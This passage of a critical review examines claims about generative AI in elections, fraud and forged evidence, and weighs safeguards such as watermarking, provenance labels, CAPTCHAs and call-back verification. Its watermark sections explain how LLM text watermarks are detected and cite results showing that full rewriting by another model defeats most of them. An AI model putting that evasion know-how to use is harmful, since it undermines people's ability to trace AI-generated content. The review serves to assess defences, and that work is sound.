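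The researchers found the network because its operators were careless. Some accounts had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal phrases, and a search for those phrases led to the rest. The search would have missed better-run networks. The study is now three years old and mainly of historical interest. It established that such botnets existed in 2023, but it could not estimate how many there were or whether they changed anybody's mind.

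Ferrara's paper on election interference makes much larger claims, including that "AI-generated botnets played a significant role" in the 2016 US presidential election. This is misleading because the bots of 2016 mostly reposted messages or followed simple scripts. Chatbots that could hold a convincing conversation came years later. The paper later calls the same accounts just "bots", which is accurate.

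The paper's list of past operations has the same problem. The list's title covers operations "enabled by AI or bots", and most entries from 2016 to 2019 involve bots, trolls, fake news or targeted advertising, with no generative AI. The entry for France in 2017 includes deepfakes, although the word only came into use at the end of that year, months after the presidential election. A reader who takes the list as a history of generative AI in elections will greatly overestimate how long the technology has been used in them.

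The claimed effects are no better supported. Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social Bots Distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election Online Discussion*, estimated that about 400,000 bots produced roughly a fifth of the Twitter conversation they studied. This measures the bots' activity rather than their effect. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) later compared Americans' exposure to Russian influence accounts on Twitter in 2016 with changes in their attitudes and voting. One percent of users received about 70 percent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion or voting behaviour. Their study did not cover every bot or platform, but it directly tested the kind of effect Ferrara asserts.

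Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) doubt that better technology will change much. In *Misinformation Reloaded?*, they argue that making false content cheaper to produce matters little because the internet already holds more of it than people care to read. Its spread is limited by demand, which comes mostly from a small group of committed users. They also argue that propagandists can already make believable falsehoods without AI, and that there is little evidence that personalised political messages work much better than ordinary ones.

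In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested the fear against cases collected by the magazine Wired. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, which fits what Daepp and colleagues heard from campaign workers in India. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the deceptive half could have been replaced cheaply by similar content made with ordinary editing, a misleading caption or an actor. A skilled impressionist, for example, could have recorded the message in the New Hampshire robocall.

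In the election paper, Ferrara concedes that confirmed cases remain "limited" and that the alarm may partly be moral panic, an exaggerated public fear of something new. He still concludes that the risks are significant and that action is urgently needed. He describes a systematic search of the literature but does not report how many studies it found or how many of them measured an effect on voters.

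Ferrara's research group has produced more useful evidence on prevalence. In *Synthetic Politics*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on images shared on X in posts about the 2024 US presidential election. The software classified about 12 percent of the images as AI-generated. Around 10 percent of users did 80 percent of the sharing, which fits the sceptics' view that a small group does most of the spreading.

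The 12 percent figure is a share of all political images in the sample, including obvious jokes and flattering fantasies that nobody would take for photographs. It isn't directly comparable with the figure in Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, which reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified. Detection software also makes mistakes in both directions. Together the figures suggest that AI images were common in 2024 and that AI deception was a small part of the misinformation that fact-checkers caught.

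The sceptics' case is weaker for conversations with chatbots. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate. In the US experiment, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot. A propagandist would first have to get voters to start the conversation and keep going, which the study did not test.

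### False evidence and convenient doubt

Ferrara's prediction about fabricated evidence has come true in civil court, though with a false witness rather than the false alibi he imagined. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), a judge in Alameda County, California, concluded that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video as witness testimony, and dismissed their case. We know about this forgery because it failed. Successful ones would look like ordinary evidence, so we can't use court records to count them.

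Lawyers have also tried the opposite tactic of suggesting that recordings offered as evidence may be fake. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash in California, the company's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about its driver-assistance system were authentic, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions about the statements under oath.

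Ferrara's 2026 paper makes such denials central to its warning but offers no court case as an example. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) provide a better test in *The Liar's Dividend*. Their experiments showed more than 15,000 American adults real political scandals, followed by the politician dismissing the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but it generally failed when they had seen it on video. At the time of those experiments, people still trusted video more than Ferrara's argument would suggest, but convincing fake video has since become much easier to make.

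Forged paperwork may be a more common problem than forged testimony, because people usually check receipts less closely than courts check testimony. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, told the Financial Times in 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14 percent of the fraudulent documents it detected that September, compared with none a year earlier. The figure covers only one company's customers and the fakes its software caught. It also doesn't show that total expense fraud rose, since some employees may have switched from forging receipts by hand to using AI.

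## Would the paper's proposed safeguards work?

Ferrara ends the 2023 article with a box of six safeguards, each explained in a few lines. The last column below adds whose cooperation each safeguard needs, which the box doesn't include.

| Safeguard | Intended mechanism | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Documents, biometric checks or CAPTCHAs (puzzles that should stop software but not people) tie content to a real source | The user and the service that hosts the content |
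| Authentication protocols | Cryptographic signatures or tokens show whether a message or request is legitimate | The sender and the recipient |
| Audience disclaimers | A notice tells people that an algorithm produced what they are seeing or hearing | The publisher |
| Content labelling | A visible tag, a sound or hidden metadata marks the item itself as AI-generated | The developer or publisher, and the platform that displays it |
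| Provenance | A record shows where an item came from and who has held it | Everyone who handles the file |
| Watermarking | A hidden signal lets software recognise generated content later | The developer, and whoever runs the detector |

Disclaimers and labels are nearly the same idea. Ferrara's recommendation of biometric identity checks is also hard to reconcile with his warning, a few pages earlier, that a cloned voice can get past them.

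Ferrara concedes that most of the six safeguards would work only for "complying actors", meaning people and companies willing to follow the rules. This is their main weakness, because the article is about people who break the rules. In a December 2023 summary, Ferrara named mitigation as a gap in the research, but left out the six safeguards and called for future work on "robust defense mechanisms". The box of safeguards is best read as a list of topics for that work.

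### A watermark in numbers

Watermarking is the easiest of the six to test, because researchers can count how often a detector succeeds. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described the method researchers still use as a baseline. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, a program uses the previous one to split the vocabulary at random into a favoured part and the rest, then raises the scores of the favoured tokens. This makes the model pick them more often when several words would do, but has almost no effect when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Anyone who knows the splitting rule can check for the watermark by recreating the splits and counting the favoured tokens, without access to the model.

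Suppose the favoured part is half the vocabulary and a text has 200 words, each a single token. Someone who knew nothing of the rule would use about 100 favoured words by chance, with a standard deviation of 7.07 (the square root of 200 × ½ × ½). The detector calculates a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance:

| Text | Favoured words | Expected by chance | z-score |
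|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, as generated | 130 | 100 | 4.24 |
| The same text after rewording halves the excess | 115 | 100 | 2.12 |
| 800 words, reworded to the same degree | 460 | 400 | 4.24 |

With a detection threshold of 4 standard deviations, the detector wrongly flags unmarked text about three times in 100,000. It flags the original text but not the reworded version. Detection works better on longer texts because the excess over chance grows in proportion to length, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of length.

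The example assumes a fairly weak watermark. In the 2023 tests, 200-token samples contained about 160 favoured tokens on average, a z-score above 8, so halving the excess would have left a typical sample just detectable. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also calculated that an attacker would have to change roughly a quarter of a long text to defeat a strict version that bans all other tokens.

That is no longer much of an obstacle, because another language model can rewrite the whole text in seconds. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SemField*, tested this with a looser threshold that wrongly flags 1 percent of human text. On two small models, the 2023 method caught more than 99 percent of untouched texts, but only 4 and 11 percent of them after a full rewrite. Their own best method still caught between 66 and 76 percent of the rewritten texts. It hides the signal in the meaning of sentences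 rather than the choice of words. The model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence and keeps the one that best fits a secret pattern, so the robustness takes a lot of computing.

Other recent results vary widely. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) reports that its method detected 82 to 97 percent of paraphrased or rewritten texts. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), paraphrasing cut detection of a different watermark to 35 percent on one model and 57 percent on another. *CORE-BREW* (2026) reports that aggressive rewriting can destroy most watermarks based on word choice, including its own.

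Researchers disagree about how much light rewording weakens detection. When Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) reworded texts sentence by sentence in *AliMark*, the 2023 method caught about 1 percent of them. When Gumma and colleagues used the same rewording program, the method caught 72 to 80 percent on two models. The result evidently depends heavily on the set-up. Both teams found that the method nearly fails after a full rewrite, the case that matters for a determined misuser.

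Watermarks are now in everyday use. Anthropic puts one in text from its newer Claude models and is adding it to older ones, but says only that it "may persist through some editing". The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*. Gumma and colleagues detected SynthID-Text 8 and 11 percent of the time after a full rewrite, although they tested it on small research models, not Claude. Android Authority reported that Anthropic also acknowledges the signal is weaker in factual passages and code, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

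Even a perfect watermark would show only that a particular model had helped with a text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own releases could give them an AI signature. The mark also can't be traced to a person, organisation or conversation, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. That protects users' privacy but offers much less of the "traceability" Ferrara hoped for.

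### Labels that readers may never see

A more basic problem with provenance records is that platforms often lose or hide them. The leading standard, Content Credentials, attaches a signed history to a file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a generated video carrying these credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. The same month Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30 percent of 516 AI-generated test posts. Labelling therefore often failed even on platforms that had promised to label such material.

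Labels that do appear have mixed effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Nearly everyone who saw an AI label believed it, but the label did not make the arguments less persuasive. This is reasonable, since whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it.

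A fake recording is different because its value as evidence depends on whether the event took place. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Some viewers still relied on the confession despite a specific warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning.

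Labels can also hurt honest publishers. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones. Publishers therefore have a reason to leave it off, and readers may assume that unlabeled content is authentic.

### Proving that somebody is real

CAPTCHAs are losing their value quickly. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, built software that solved all the image puzzles they gave it from one of Google's widely used systems. Newer puzzles at first held up better. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025), people solved 93 percent of a varied set, while the best AI agent solved 40 percent. Agents have improved a great deal since then and can probably now solve well over 40 percent. CAPTCHAs also test only whether a human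 is present, so they don't stop human fraudsters.

Document checks require more, but they often rely on a photograph of a card and a face. In January 2024, Reddit users showed how to generate an invented person and that person's proof of identity, an example Ferrara includes in the 2026 paper. A check is stronger when it uses the issuer's records or a cryptographic key stored in the document, because a convincing picture can't reproduce either. Ferrara's 2023 list groups digital certificates with biometrics, as if they offered similar protection.

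### What the law now requires

The European Union's AI Act was still a proposal when Ferrara wrote the article. Its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and a provider that fails to mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

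The EU AI Act separates the duty to mark AI output from the duty to tell readers about it. A publisher need not label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, observed that the result can look odd, because Claude marks human writing that it only proofread, which the Act exempts, while a fully AI-written article can appear without a label. According to Uuk, the drafters of the accompanying code of practice also discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, below which watermarking could harm the quality of a text. Many scam messages are shorter than 150 words.

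China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible or audible labels on many kinds of generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users about material that seems to be generated. This requirement fills a gap in Ferrara's list, which gives platforms no specific duties, but the check depends on metadata that people misusing the content can remove.

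In May 2025, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The EU has gone further and banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of identifiable people without their consent. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

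None of Ferrara's six safeguards does what these last two laws do. A label doesn't help the victim of a sexual deepfake, because the harm doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Removing the deepfake helps even if its maker doesn't cooperate, although copies may spread before the platform acts.

### A call in a cloned voice

Suppose a finance employee gets a call from someone who sounds like the chief executive and wants an urgent payment to a new supplier. Listening carefully is a poor defence. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80 percent of the time.

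A fraudster who calls using an artificial voice will not disclose it, so disclaimers and labels do nothing. Live calls, genuine or fake, have no file history to inspect, so its absence doesn't show that a call is fake. Some commercial voice generators add an audio watermark, but a fraudster can choose one that doesn't, and an ordinary telephone wouldn't check for the watermark anyway.

Proof of identity might make it harder to rent a phone line, but a criminal can use a stolen account or call from another country. If the company identifies its executives by voice, the check helps an impostor who has cloned an executive's voice.

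Authentication is the most promising of the six safeguards, provided it verifies the right thing. American phone companies already sign calls to vouch for the caller's number. The company that carried the New Hampshire robocalls had given them the highest level of assurance, and paid $1 million in 2024 to settle the resulting case with the Federal Communications Commission. Even if the signature had been accurate, voters would have learned only which number was calling, not whose voice they heard.

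Calling back works better. The employee hangs up, finds the chief executive's number in the company directory and calls to ask whether the request is real. The fraudster controls the first call but usually not the second, so it doesn't matter how good the imitation is or whether it came from software or a talented mimic. Nobody has settled which it was in the 2019 fraud. One call to a colleague on a known number could also have exposed the fake meeting at Arup, and parents who receive a ransom call can ring their child.

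The employee must take the phone number from their own records, since a fraudster could supply a false one. The method fails if criminals have taken over the real executive's phone or have an accomplice inside the company. It also fails if staff are afraid to question an executive's order, so it works better as a fixed rule for large payments than when each employee has to decide whether to check.

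### Trusting procedures instead of appearances

Call-backs do not appear in the 2023 list. In the 2026 paper, Ferrara recommends "out-of-band verification" for high-value transfers, meaning confirmation through a separate channel. This is part of a programme with five parts:

| Part | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Provenance | Signed records for official announcements, major news, election information, court evidence and payment approvals |
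| Platform governance | Less amplification of unverified media during elections and crises; limits on new accounts; rapid help for victims of impersonation |
| Institutional procedures | Separate confirmation of large payments; approvals that ignore voices and faces; records of who has handled evidence |
| Public resilience | Reliance on authenticated channels; awareness of tactics such as false urgency |
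| Policy | Disclosure of synthetic political advertising; duties to respond to impersonation and sexual deepfakes; minimum authentication standards |

These proposals are based on a shift from "artifact-based trust", where a bank pays because the voice or invoice seems right, to "process-based trust", where it pays because the request went through steps that a forger can't easily imitate.

Ferrara's revised safeguards fix the most serious weakness of the 2023 list by relying on potential victims, who have every reason to comply, to follow the rules. A bank, for example, can insist on a call-back whether or not the caller cooperates. Ferrara also stops relying on biometric cues to approve payments, gives platforms a role, and accepts that people can strip metadata and remove watermarks. Provenance is now used to confirm that content is genuine, so an unsigned video is treated as unconfirmed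 rather than fake. This is more realistic than trying to label every fake.

Ferrara proposes measuring progress, such as by the share of widely seen media with verifiable provenance or the time a correction takes to spread, but supplies no measurements. The paper also doesn't rank the five parts of its proposal by cost or likely benefit. A company could introduce call-backs within a week, but provenance works only if cameras, editing software and platforms support the same standard, and the 2025 tests suggest that platforms are the weak point.

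Procedures also cause delays. A call-back takes a few minutes, which is trivial for a transfer of millions but not when repeated for every small invoice. Slowing the spread of unverified video during a crisis would delay fakes, but also genuine footage from a witness whose phone doesn't sign its recordings.

"GenAI Against Humanity" gives privacy less attention than it deserves. A record of who filmed a protest, where and when would help a court, but it would also help a hostile government find the person who filmed it. Identity checks create stores of documents that criminals can steal and use for the impersonation the checks are supposed to prevent.

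Ferrara pays more attention to exclusion. People without verified accounts, specialist tools or lawyers will find it harder to prove that their evidence is genuine, and he asks institutions to provide accessible ways to authenticate it and to appeal. A tenant with an unsigned phone video of a leaking ceiling should not lose to a landlord merely because the landlord's records are digitally signed.
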